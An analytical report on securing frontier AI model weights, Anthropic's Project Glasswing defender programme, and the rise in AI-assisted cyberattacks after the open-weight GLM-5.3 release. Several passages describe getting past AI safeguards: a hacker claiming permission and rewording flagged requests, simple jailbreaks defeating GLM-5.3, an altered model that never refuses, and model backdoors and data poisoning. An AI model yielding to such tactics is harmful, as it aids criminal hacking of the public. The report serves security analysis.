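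Companies have little commercial reason to pay for all of this themselves. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) recommends that governments share classified intelligence with developers and help fund measures that no single company can justify. More than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts helped rank the paper's proposals, and a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage ranked as the most important. Three of the paper's authors work for a company that sells security assessments to developers and could profit from some of the recommendations, as the paper discloses. The basic argument is still sound, because the public would bear much of the harm if a criminal group stole a dangerous model. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (Nevo) proposes a national programme to reach the top security level.

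### Why security has to come first

After a closed model gains a new ability, defenders can keep fixing software during the months before other developers catch up. But the model's weights have to be secure by the day training finishes, because a thief can take them from then on. If that protection takes three years to build, work has to start at least three years before the model exists. For Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it would have had to start by April 2023, about a year before RAND published its security scale.

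Much of the delay comes from buildings and chips. A company can't easily add shielding and controlled entrances to a finished data centre. Thiergart and colleagues want future AI chips to protect their own memory even if an attacker controls the computer around them. Chipmakers take years to develop such features, so a company has to ask for them while the chip is still being designed. Vetting staff and training them to work under tighter rules also takes time.

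The task force, founded in 2025, wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. It is mainly concerned with companies close to automating AI research, and according to the draft, OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028. The security could therefore arrive after the models that need it.

A few companies are also easier to protect than many. Officials can brief three security teams on classified threats and inspect three sets of data centres. If each company holding a model independently had a 5% chance of losing it to thieves in a given year, the chance of at least one theft that year would be 14% with three companies and 64% with 20.

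### What security cannot prevent

Good security can't stop another developer from independently training an equally capable model or publishing its weights. RAND points out that securing particular copies of a model has no value once the model is public. For a given level of hacking ability, even perfect protection of the weights may therefore preserve only the existing lag of a few months. Stopping distillation might lengthen that lag, but nobody has published a good estimate of how much. Uren doubts that the United States can defeat the whole network of companies and resellers involved.

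These limits affect which level is worth paying for. SL3 could keep a new hacking model away from most criminals during those months, and many of its measures are good practice anyway. SL5 would be an expensive way to protect an ability that will soon be public. It makes more sense for models that could speed up AI research, since a thief could use them to build better models, or for methods that would stay secret for years if no one stole them.

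### The cost to scrutiny and defence

Restricting access to the weights alone does fairly little to hinder independent researchers and people who defend computer systems, the groups that critics of secrecy worry tighter security will keep out. A hospital's security team and most outside testers can use a model through the developer's service without having the weights. Researchers who study a model's internal workings need closer access. The SL5 draft would have them work inside the enclaves, so a developer would have to vet outsiders and let them in.

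Secrecy about methods has a greater downside, because other researchers can't check or improve a safety technique they have never heard of. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no position on which methods companies should share, and they say it is highly contested whether wider sharing is good for society. A sensible policy would be to publish safety methods by default and restrict methods that mainly increase dangerous abilities, though some methods both improve safety and increase dangerous abilities.

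Defences against distillation can also interfere with testing. AISI's hacking tests used up to 100 million tokens in a single run, and an unknown tester doing the same from a new account would look much like a distiller. If the developer's defences then altered the model's answers, the test might underestimate what the model can do. Developers could prevent this by registering testers in advance and exempting them from altered answers.

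### Standards that outlast the lead

Under the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, developers of the riskiest models should guard them against theft, except for any model less capable than one whose weights are already public.

Security requirements for buildings, chips and staff protect future models as well as current ones. A data centre secured for this year's strongest model can also hold its successor, and its security remains useful as long as the company has something worth stealing. Regulators should therefore apply these standards to whichever unreleased models are most capable at the time, and review which models are covered as rivals catch up.

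Protection against tampering remains useful even after a model is published and many people have it. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to guard against attackers who poison training data or plant a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave when its input contains a particular trigger. A hospital that downloads an open-weight model to search its software for flaws has to trust that nobody altered the model before or after its release. Checking the training data and signing the published file would help justify that trust.

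## Giving defenders the strongest models first

While a developer keeps a model's weights secure, it can give software defenders access to the model before attackers have anything comparable. The defenders use it to find and fix flaws in their own code, then send the fixes to users. When attackers later get a similar model, fewer flaws are left for them to exploit.

Anthropic began the best-known attempt to give defenders early access, Project Glasswing, on 7 April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company gave Claude Mythos Preview to 11 launch partners, including Microsoft, Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It offered them up to $100 million in free use. Anthropic did not release the model to the public because no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough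 to prevent misuse.

The model found flaws that people and older tools had missed for years. One flaw in OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem.

### From a suspected flaw to an installed repair

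The model first produces a *candidate*, a suspected flaw that may turn out to be harmless or nonexistent. When Anthropic scans open-source software, an outside security firm usually reproduces the problem, reassesses its severity and looks for an existing fix. The program's *maintainers*, who are often volunteers, then receive a private report and have to write, test and release a patch.

By convention, whoever found the flaw publishes the details after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if one appears sooner. The delay gives users time to update, which they need because a published patch can show attackers what was wrong with the old version. Each machine stays exposed through the *patch gap*, the time between the patch's publication and its arrival on that machine.

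For example, Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library used by billions of devices. The flaw let an attacker run a convincing fake of a bank's website. The maintainers have patched the library, but each device stays vulnerable until its manufacturer adopts the new version and its owner installs it.

A company that controls its own software can do most of this itself. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

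### Why repair limits the head start

By 22 May, Anthropic and its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Anthropic's own scan of over 1,000 open-source projects had produced 23,019 candidate flaws, 6,202 of which the model rated high or critical. Reviewers had assessed 1,752 of those 6,202 and confirmed 90.6% as real and 62.4% as high or critical, so most of the model's errors were in rating severity.

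Anthropic had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to maintainers, though for about a third of them the rating came only from the model. Maintainers had patched 75. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws.

Anthropic said the number of patches was small because most reports were less than 90 days old, some maintainers had probably fixed flaws without announcing it, and maintainers were overloaded. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

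Later figures support the last explanation. The table covers flaws of all severities in open-source software. In *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, Coopersmith (2026) quoted on a security mailing list the May totals for reports and patches. In *Glasswing*, Cornelißen (2026) checked the November totals.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
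| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of reports | 6% | 12% |

Between those dates, Anthropic's models flagged about 91 new candidate flaws a day, its report count rose by 21 a day, and maintainers patched about three flaws a day. At that pace, it would take nearly four years to clear the reports without a known patch. The real backlog is smaller, because some reports are wrong or trivial and some patches go uncounted, but a faster search would still mainly have added to it.

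Companies fix flaws in their own code faster than open-source projects do. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, an Anthropic product that scans customers' software, users patched over 2,100 flaws with a publicly available model. Anthropic says open-source repairs are slower because they usually require volunteers and coordinated disclosure.

Besides the $100 million in credits, Anthropic donated $4 million to open-source security organisations at launch, so more money went into finding flaws than into helping volunteers repair them. This comparison slightly understates the support for repairs, because partners also use the model to write patches. But somebody has to review those patches too, since AI-written patches can introduce new flaws, as The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) notes.

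Checking reports more carefully may help. Cornelißen's own, much smaller AI scanning project sent 15 open-source projects 120 findings, each with evidence that maintainers could reproduce. Cornelißen reports that 80% of the findings are now fixed. The projects received an average of eight findings each, about the same as in Anthropic's effort, so the number of reports alone may not explain Anthropic's much lower fix rate. However, Cornelißen may have chosen more responsive projects.

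### Expansion since June

On 2 June Anthropic announced that it would admit about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries to Project Glasswing. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how the company is shifting its support from finding flaws towards reporting and fixing them and distributing the patches. Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within six to 12 months. Moonshot published the weights of a model with comparable hacking ability five months later, slightly sooner than the lower end of that forecast.

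In October Anthropic reported higher totals, saying that Glasswing partners had verified at least 129,000 flaws between April and July and that its own scans of open-source software had added 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of these flaws had been rated high or critical by then. The figures rely partly on a survey that only some partners answered, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher.

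Two days later Anthropic wrote that the project had not yet reduced cyber risk enough, and it started two further programmes, one for critical infrastructure and one for open-source software. The open-source programme, OSS Scanner, lets maintainers ask for vulnerability reports that no person has checked. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) explains that its models had found over 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities, but its reviewers had assessed only about 6,000.

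Skipping the human check gets reports to maintainers sooner, but it also gives them more work. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) describes 45 reports that Anthropic sent to the maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Of the 34 published by early November, the curl project had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low severity. It had yet to assess the other nine.

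### What outsiders can check

Security expert Bruce Schneier, an early critic, objected in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (June 2026) that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing the details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. The public evidence for Mythos's advantage is stronger for attacking than for finding flaws. AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks. Mozilla's results suggest an improvement in finding flaws too, but they don't come from a controlled comparison.

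Anthropic had a good reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws, but it could have published more about its overall results. The Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* (2026) found in June that Anthropic had revealed the details of only 27 of the 1,611 entries in its public ledger. The paper suggested publishing combined data on the types of flaw, the cost of finding them and maintainers' responses, none of which would help an attacker find a particular flaw.

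The ledger does let outsiders verify some claims later. For each finding, Anthropic publishes a *hash*, a code calculated from the full description that would change if the description changed. Once the details are public, anyone can confirm that Anthropic had recorded the same description when it published the hash.

The security company VulnCheck has audited the ledger several times. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 217 findings marked as fixed by 2 November, only 15 more than in September, while Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings. Repairs were faster than this comparison suggests. As Cornelißen points out, Anthropic's dashboard also counts patches released by maintainers who never answered the report. It listed 629 patches, up 208 from the 421 it listed in September.

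Anthropic defines a duplicate in its ledger as a finding that matches another of its own findings. The rise in duplicates from two to more than 1,600 therefore suggests that Anthropic was reporting the same flaws more than once, and in November it lowered some of its totals for that reason. VulnCheck also misread this rise, taking it as a sign that other people were finding the flaws first. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), an earlier audit by the same VulnCheck researcher, provides better evidence of delay. It found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

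Among the flaws in that audit that both Claude and the maintainers rated for severity, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers. Claude's ratings are therefore a poor way to decide which flaws an overworked volunteer should fix first.

Anthropic's headline accuracy of 94.2% covers only the 6,376 findings that outside firms had reviewed, about 17% of the total. It also counts duplicates and flaws that maintainers decline to fix as correct, though reporting these can waste a maintainer's time.

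VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic, and it doubts that the rest were as dangerous as the launch implied. But the low number could mean either that the other flaws were harmless or that defenders fixed them in time.

Outsiders can say much less about the partners' results, which make up most of the total. Companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can fix flaws in their own products without announcing them, and those repairs don't appear in the ledger. The dashboard also doesn't measure how many users have installed a patch. Anthropic, which sells the model, and VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, both have a commercial interest.

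### Who chose the defenders

Anthropic chose the members, and for the June expansion it looked for organisations whose code many others depend on. It estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New members also had to meet its security requirements. Starting with software suppliers makes sense because one fix can protect all of a supplier's customers.

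But this selection left out many of the organisations that would suffer from an attack. In April, Goldstein wrote in *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI*, for the Council on Foreign Relations, that Glasswing would initially reach only a tiny part of the world's vulnerable infrastructure, and expected American interests to come first. The June group included more countries and industries such as power, water and healthcare, but many of its members were suppliers, not the hospitals or water companies that use their products.

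HaystackID suggests that insurers could also charge organisations more, or offer them narrower cover, if neither the organisations nor their security suppliers have access to the strongest models.

Small open-source projects have a similar problem. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) says the service is for established projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. That is sensible, since more reports won't help a volunteer who can't deal with the current ones. But it also means that the projects least able to fix their code benefit least from the service.

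A private company also decided which of its competitors could use the model. Google was a launch partner, but OpenAI was not. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 that same month, which scored only three points below Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's hacking index, although Goldstein cited reports that OpenAI was about six months behind.

Anthropic suggested at launch that an independent body might eventually run such projects, but in October security teams were still applying to the company. An independent body could publish its admission rules, hear appeals and reserve places for organisations that can't pay.

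### From selected partners to trusted access

Anthropic first restricted the whole model to selected organisations. Under *trusted access*, a developer can instead offer a model widely with safeguards and remove some of them for vetted users. HaystackID reports that on 7 May, a month after Glasswing began, OpenAI released GPT-5.5-Cyber, which is more permissive about security work.

Anthropic has moved in the same direction. In June it publicly released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards. In October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three levels of access. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malicious software and responding to attacks. Red Team Access adds authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems. Specialized Access has the fewest safeguards, and existing Glasswing members are moving to it.

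The access levels differ greatly in how much the safeguards block. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 hacking tasks, the safeguards blocked all 50 for ordinary users, 46 for users with Defense Access and none for users with Red Team Access. With Red Team Access, the model completed 34 tasks, the same number as with no safeguards. For these tasks, safety at the Red Team level therefore depended on choosing honest users and keeping others out of their accounts. Both can fail, since outsiders got into Mythos during its most restricted trial, and resellers of Claude have paid people to pass its identity checks.

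A developer can also share only the model's results. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026), Anthropic began using Mythos 5 in August to scan business customers' code without giving most of them direct access to the model. A customer without access can repair the flaws the model finds but cannot use it against someone else's network. The developer still has to check that the code belongs to the customer, because a list of flaws in another company's software would help an attacker.

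These arrangements answer part of Saxe's objection that restrictions mostly hold back defenders, because they could bring in thousands of organisations that Glasswing had no room for. But Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need such tools, and the more it admits, the harder it becomes to vet them all.

### When a head start favours defenders

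*Tipping the Scales*, which the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) published seven months before Glasswing began, helps explain when early access is worth having. It argues that AI can help defenders because it works quickly and can watch far more systems than people can. Defenders can also share what they learn, while attackers usually have to work in secret. Whether these strengths give defenders an advantage depends on what the tools cost to run and how soon defenders adopt them.

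Models cost the most to run when they are new, which is also when early access matters most. The paper estimates that the price of a given level of ability falls at least tenfold a year, but the newest models still cost tens of dollars per million output tokens. Mythos Preview was to cost $125 per million output tokens after its free credits ran out.

Suppose a thorough search of one system costs $10,000. A company with 1,000 different systems would need $10 million, whereas an attacker could choose one promising system and spend $10,000. If all 1,000 were copies of the same program, its maker could search the code once, for $10,000, and send everyone the fix. Early access therefore helps defenders most when they share software, and less when the weaknesses come from how each organisation has set up its own network.

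The benefit also depends on how many flaws remain. CNAS argues that complex software contains an effectively inexhaustible supply, so stronger models will keep finding more. If so, defenders can't remove every flaw during a head start, but they can still remove those that attackers would probably find first. Maintainers had patched 18 flaws before hearing from Anthropic, which suggests that different people sometimes find the same ones. But a later model may find flaws that Mythos Preview missed, so defenders will need early access to that model too.

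Slow adoption could cancel the advantage even if the model were free. In a 2024 trial by the American cybersecurity agency CISA, analysts sometimes needed a lot of time to learn an AI tool and gained almost nothing from it. Models have improved greatly since then, but CNAS is still right that overworked security teams are unlikely to adopt a complicated tool unless it is ready to use and clearly helps. Defenders also have to be more careful than attackers, who can try again after a failed attempt. A hospital, for example, can't install a patch that might shut down its patient records.

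To reduce this delay, Anthropic's new infrastructure programme sends engineers to work with the people who protect power grids, water systems and transport networks. Similar help with testing and installing patches may do more for a small hospital than direct access to Mythos, because the hospital can't repair most of the software it uses.

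## What happened when open-weight models caught up in hacking

Defenders' head start with the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview began on 7 April 2026 and lasted five to seven months, depending on which open-weight model counts as comparable. Attacks using AI rose that autumn, but it is hard to tell how many depended on the new open-weight models.

### When the head start ended

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, 129 days after Project Glasswing began. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. The public could therefore download the model from about 28 August, which gave defenders about 143 days from the start of Glasswing.

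Some Anthropic researchers consider this the end of the head start, writing in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived" (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). But GLM-5.3 scored five points below Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's hacking index. By a stricter standard, the head start ended on 4 November, when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which AISI found comparable to the newer Claude Mythos 5. That was 211 days after Glasswing began.

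In June 2026, Anthropic's Jason Clinton forecast that defenders would have seven to ten months, followed by about 18 hard months. If the seven to ten months are counted from June, they would have ended between January and April 2027, so both models came early. If they are counted from April, they would have ended in early November at the soonest. Kimi K3.1 Pro came at almost exactly that time, but GLM-5.3 came over two months earlier. A security team that had planned to be ready by January would have been two to four months late. It is too early to judge the rest of the forecast. If the hard months began with GLM-5.3, they would last until early 2028.

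GLM-5.3 was difficult to forecast because it came only two months after GLM-5.2. Z.ai writes in *GLM-5.3*, its description of the model, that both versions use the same base model and all the improvements came from post-training. It says hacking ability developed "faster than we expected", although according to Axios the company had deliberately let the model practise hacking tasks in controlled environments. Anyone watching for a large new pretraining run would have had no warning. GLM-5.2's weights were already public, so another group with enough computing power could have attempted the same improvement.

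### How close GLM-5.3 came to the closed models

GLM-5.3 was closer to the frontier in finding flaws than in exploiting them. In Z.ai's own tests, it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which measures how well a model finds known vulnerabilities, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that on ExploitBench, which tests building attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. In a six-hour test called ExploitGym, GLM-5.3 completed 130 tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247. Mythos 5 is newer than Mythos Preview, the April model, so GLM-5.3 probably trailed Mythos Preview by less than this.

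A timed test may also understate what an attacker can do with a cheap model. *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson, 2026) describes research by the security company XBOW on models below the frontier, including GLM-5.2. By August, such models could keep going through a long task, whereas six months earlier they would get lost. A user could therefore spend the money saved by choosing a cheaper model on longer or repeated runs. Albert Ziegler, XBOW's head of AI, thinks cheaper models can overtake frontier models this way. But the extra runs help only on tasks the cheaper model is able to do, and AISI had found that GLM-5.2 stalled partway through an attack on a simulated network.

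Government testers confirmed that GLM-5.3 was a large advance for open-weight models. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) had judged the earlier version about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February. CAISI called GLM-5.3 "the most cyber-capable open-weight" model in an assessment published on 17 September, as quoted by Fasano and colleagues. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). This matches Z.ai's own claim.

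In the most direct comparison with Mythos Preview, Fasano and colleagues found that GLM-5.3 is also strong at building complete exploits without human help. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has a commercial interest in portraying GLM-5.3 as dangerous, but the tests by others support the same conclusion.

*Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Irregular tested whether GLM-5.3 could carry out whole attacks, using 13 scenarios drawn from real incidents. In each, the model had to choose a route into a simulated network and recover from failed attempts. It completed three of the 13 at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. In those three, it used a foothold in one application to reach internal services, coordinated work across several machines and repaired its own scripts. Irregular first saw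 this kind of progress from closed models with GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025, eight months before GLM-5.3.

Irregular also found a reason to doubt some of the high scores for finding flaws. In a separate test, researchers planted vulnerabilities in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Memorised code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs they examined. A model that has memorised the original program can detect a change without identifying why it is dangerous. GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory even when the researchers told it not to.

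Closed models also rely on memorised code, so this doesn't necessarily change the ranking. But it means a score on public code may overstate how well a model would do on a company's private software, which was not in its training data.

### How well the safeguards worked

Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. Irregular's testers met no refusals in the 13 scenarios, but such testers usually present their work as an exercise, which may make a model more willing to help.

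Better safeguards would have limited value anyway, because anyone who downloads the weights can alter them. In *we have a year to fix security everywhere* (2026), the programmer jyn describes an altered version of GLM-5.3 Flash, a faster and cheaper model that Z.ai released at about the same time. The group that altered it claims it no longer refuses any request in a standard test covering cybercrime, biological weapons and other illegal acts. jyn estimates that the hardware to run Flash costs $5,000 to $15,000. A criminal group could easily afford that, and no hosting company would see how the group used the model. However, most published hacking tests cover the full GLM-5.3, so Flash's hacking ability is less certain.

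Closed models have not been reliably safe either. Uren describes a hacker in Ethiopia who broke into at least 14 companies with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. He was so unskilled that he left his résumé, with his full name, on a server he was using for attacks, where investigators found it. He told the models that he had permission to test the companies' systems. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one request and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and he was able to continue by rewording them.

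Uren concludes that a model can't distinguish criminal hacking from authorised testing without information about who the user is. Z.ai can't check the identity of people who run GLM-5.3 on their own machines, or stop them from using it.

### Turning published fixes into attacks

Turning a published patch into an attack within days used to require a lot of expertise or access to a closed frontier model. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested for Epoch AI whether an unsophisticated attacker could now do it with GLM-5.3.

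The researchers targeted Firefox because Mozilla publishes fixes in the browser's source code before it sends them to users. GLM-5.3 received only information available when each version came out. It could not have memorised the fixes, because they appeared after Z.ai had published the model. It built working attacks on all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, the fastest in 12 hours. A Firefox user only had to visit a web page for the attacker to read files on the user's computer.

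Each attack cost about $1,000 in computation, excluding most of the preparation. The whole Firefox project cost more than $100,000, including a realistic test environment and early trials, so an attacker starting from nothing might spend much more than $1,000 on the first success. A similar sum spent on Google's Chrome browser produced no working attack. The attacks on the latest Firefox versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October.

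Ament and colleagues recommend that software makers keep security fixes private until they are ready to ship them, and move fixes from test versions to users faster. They also advise against publishing several fixes at once if an attacker could combine the flaws. Firefox and Chrome now both update weekly, but an attacker who needs less than two days to exploit a flaw can still use it for most of that week. Secrecy will be awkward for open-source projects whose volunteers review changes in public. It may also protect users less over time, because Anthropic has shown that Mythos can work out, without the source code, what a Windows update fixed.

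A flaw that Glasswing found and a maintainer fixed may be more dangerous to users during the patch gap than it was before anyone knew about it.

### Disclosures and attacks in the autumn

Lambert notes that the "Black October" wave of disclosures included PHP2Shell and flaws in GitLab, a service that programmers use to store and manage code. Some of these disclosures may have resulted from defenders' work. Under the usual 90-day rule, a flaw reported in late July, before GLM-5.3, would become public in late October even if no attacker had ever found it. Z.ai itself had listed 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects by the day it announced GLM-5.3.

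Evidence of actual attacks comes mainly from government agencies. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to closed ones. The NCSC found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not a new kind of attack. It thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

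Japan has the most striking numbers. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that the country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, about 52 a day. In the spring it had received fewer than 200 a month, or under seven a day. Investigators think many of the October breaches involved AI. However, a single break-in at a company that stores data for hundreds of clients could produce hundreds of reports. The figures also don't show whether the increase began in June, when GLM-5.2 appeared, or in September.

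On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026). The warning is better evidence of attempted attacks than of damage, because a campaign can target a power company without getting into its systems, let alone cutting off the electricity.

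Lambert also mentions that hackers may have stolen billions of dollars from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October. But he points out that the industry has a long history of such thefts, so this one is weak evidence of what AI has changed.

### How much the new open-weight models contributed

The timing suggests that GLM-5.3 contributed to the rise in attacks. Its weights became public at the end of August, and the NCSC dates the rise from September. Some of the attackers were also using cheap open models. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out too late to have contributed to any attacks before November.

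Other causes could have produced a similar pattern. Attackers could already use GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released in April, and resellers offered access to other closed models. In XBOW's tests, GPT-5.5 missed 10% of the vulnerabilities, while GPT-5 missed 40%. GPT-5.5 also did better without a program's source code than GPT-5 did with it, which matters because attackers often don't have the code. Older open-weight models were useful too. The week Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, researchers at the company Dream reported that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

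The large number of patches may have helped attackers, as the Firefox experiment suggests. By the autumn, security teams were also looking harder for signs of AI, so they may have attributed more attacks to it than they would have in the spring.

AI may have made a significant difference even though no new kinds of attack appeared. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that no single task holds back most criminal groups, and that a private AI agent could transform their work by helping with many tasks, from breaking into a network to spreading through it, while a person only checks in occasionally. If Saxe is right, the main effect would be more attacks of familiar kinds, which is what the NCSC described.

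Investigators can sometimes identify the model behind an attack. In the case from Ethiopia, they could read what the hacker had asked the models to do because they had a copy of his working files. When an attacker uses a closed model, its developer may also have records. No developer has such records when the model runs on the attacker's own machine, so agencies will probably undercount attacks with open-weight models unless they gain access to more of those machines. Until then, the evidence supports only the claim that open-weight models contributed to some of the increase. It doesn't show how much of the increase came from GLM-5.3.

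### Whether an open Mythos would have been "fine"

A few weeks before Black October, Lambert argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published the weights of Mythos in April. His evidence was that GLM-5.3 had by then been public for over a month and little seemed to have changed. He expected such a leak to increase cybersecurity incidents by accelerating existing trends, not by causing a sudden jump in risk. He wrote that the people warning about open weights had in effect made a testable prediction, and that they were likely to be wrong.

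He was responding to strong warnings. The podcast host Rob Wiblin had said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states obtained Mythos. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz had expected "chaos", because attackers would gain access to unknown flaws in almost all software. Anthropic was more cautious in its announcement of Glasswing, warning that the consequences "could be severe".

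On 30 October, after the wave of disclosures, Lambert still largely stood by his argument but was "nervous", and he was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how companies build and maintain software. He thought the word suited people who already expected AI to bring difficulties but understated the problem for those who didn't. He also gave more credit to safety researchers who had predicted instability without predicting collapse. In his view, the Firefox result shows that many steps separate an exploit from real harm, since an attacker still has to get people to visit the malicious page.

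The events of the autumn support the milder part of his argument. Nothing in the public record up to early December resembles a general failure of infrastructure, and the NCSC's description of faster and cheaper attacks fits an acceleration of existing trends. The Japanese figures fit less well. The daily rate rose more than sevenfold, and if that increase turned out to consist of separate attacks that depended on AI, it would be hard to call it an acceleration.

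But his claim about April doesn't follow from what happened after August. When GLM-5.3 came out, Glasswing's members had spent almost five months finding and repairing flaws, and OpenAI had a similar programme called Daybreak. If Mythos had been open-weight in April, attackers would have faced software without those repairs. A calm September could mean that the danger had always been small, or that the head start had reduced it. A month is also very little time for criminals to put a new model to use.

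The head start may instead have been too short for most defenders to use. By early November, maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. jyn wrote in September that Glasswing and Daybreak were running out of time and that the industry had about a year to repair its software. Uren had concluded in June that governments should prepare for a world in which anyone can run a model like Mythos 5 on a desktop computer.

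The NCSC's findings also complicate this reading. If good practice would have stopped nearly all the attacks it saw, most victims were probably breached through weaknesses that security teams already knew how to fix. Another six months of searching for unknown flaws would have done little for an organisation that installs updates a year late or protects its accounts with only a password. Such organisations needed help with basic security, which would have been useful long before Mythos existed.

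The open-weight models also helped defenders. The AI company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach involving OpenAI's models because safeguards on American frontier models kept those models from helping. Z.ai began offering to scan open-source projects for their maintainers on the day it announced GLM-5.3. Any estimate of the harm from open release should subtract the attacks that such work prevented, though nobody has counted them.

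### A comparison that could settle it

The number of attacks in the autumn can't show what would have happened without a head start. To estimate that, testers could give Mythos Preview the versions of widely used programs that people were running on 7 April, count how many working attacks it produces for a fixed budget, and then repeat the test with the versions they were running on 28 August. A large fall in the count would mean that an open Mythos would have been considerably more dangerous in April than in August, while a small fall would suggest that the head start achieved little, at least for those programs.

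Software changes over five months for many reasons, so the testers would also need comparable programs whose makers were outside Glasswing. Suppose successful attacks fell from 20 to 8 against programs in the project and from 20 to 16 against the others. Early access would probably explain the difference of eight attacks. The comparison would be imperfect, because Anthropic chose members whose software mattered most, and those companies may have been better at repairs anyway. The testers would also have to use a model that had not memorised any of the later patches.

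This experiment would test the software that companies had released, but people often run older versions. Investigators could therefore sample the autumn's successful attacks and check what defenders knew about each weakness before the end of August.

| What investigators find | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| A fix had existed since before April, but the victim had not installed it | Basic security mattered more than early access |
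| Defenders fixed the flaw between April and August, but the victim had not installed the fix | The head start was long enough for repair but not for distribution |
| Defenders had found the flaw, but no fix existed | The head start was too short for repair |
| No defender had found the flaw | Defenders needed a longer or broader search |

If most attacks fell into the first row, Lambert would be right that keeping Mythos closed made little difference to most victims. Attacks in the second and third rows would support those who think five months was too short. Faster updates would help with the second row, and more paid maintainers with the third.

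VulnCheck counted few exploited flaws among those credited to Anthropic, which suggests that the numbers in the second and third rows may be small. But that count covers only published flaws, mostly in open-source software, and attacks often take months to become known. The NCSC, the FBI and Japan's regulator hold many of the incident records that a proper sample would need. Anthropic has the list of flaws it found but hasn't published, and the hashes in its public ledger would let investigators confirm when it recorded each one.

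## Preparing biological defences before the capability spreads

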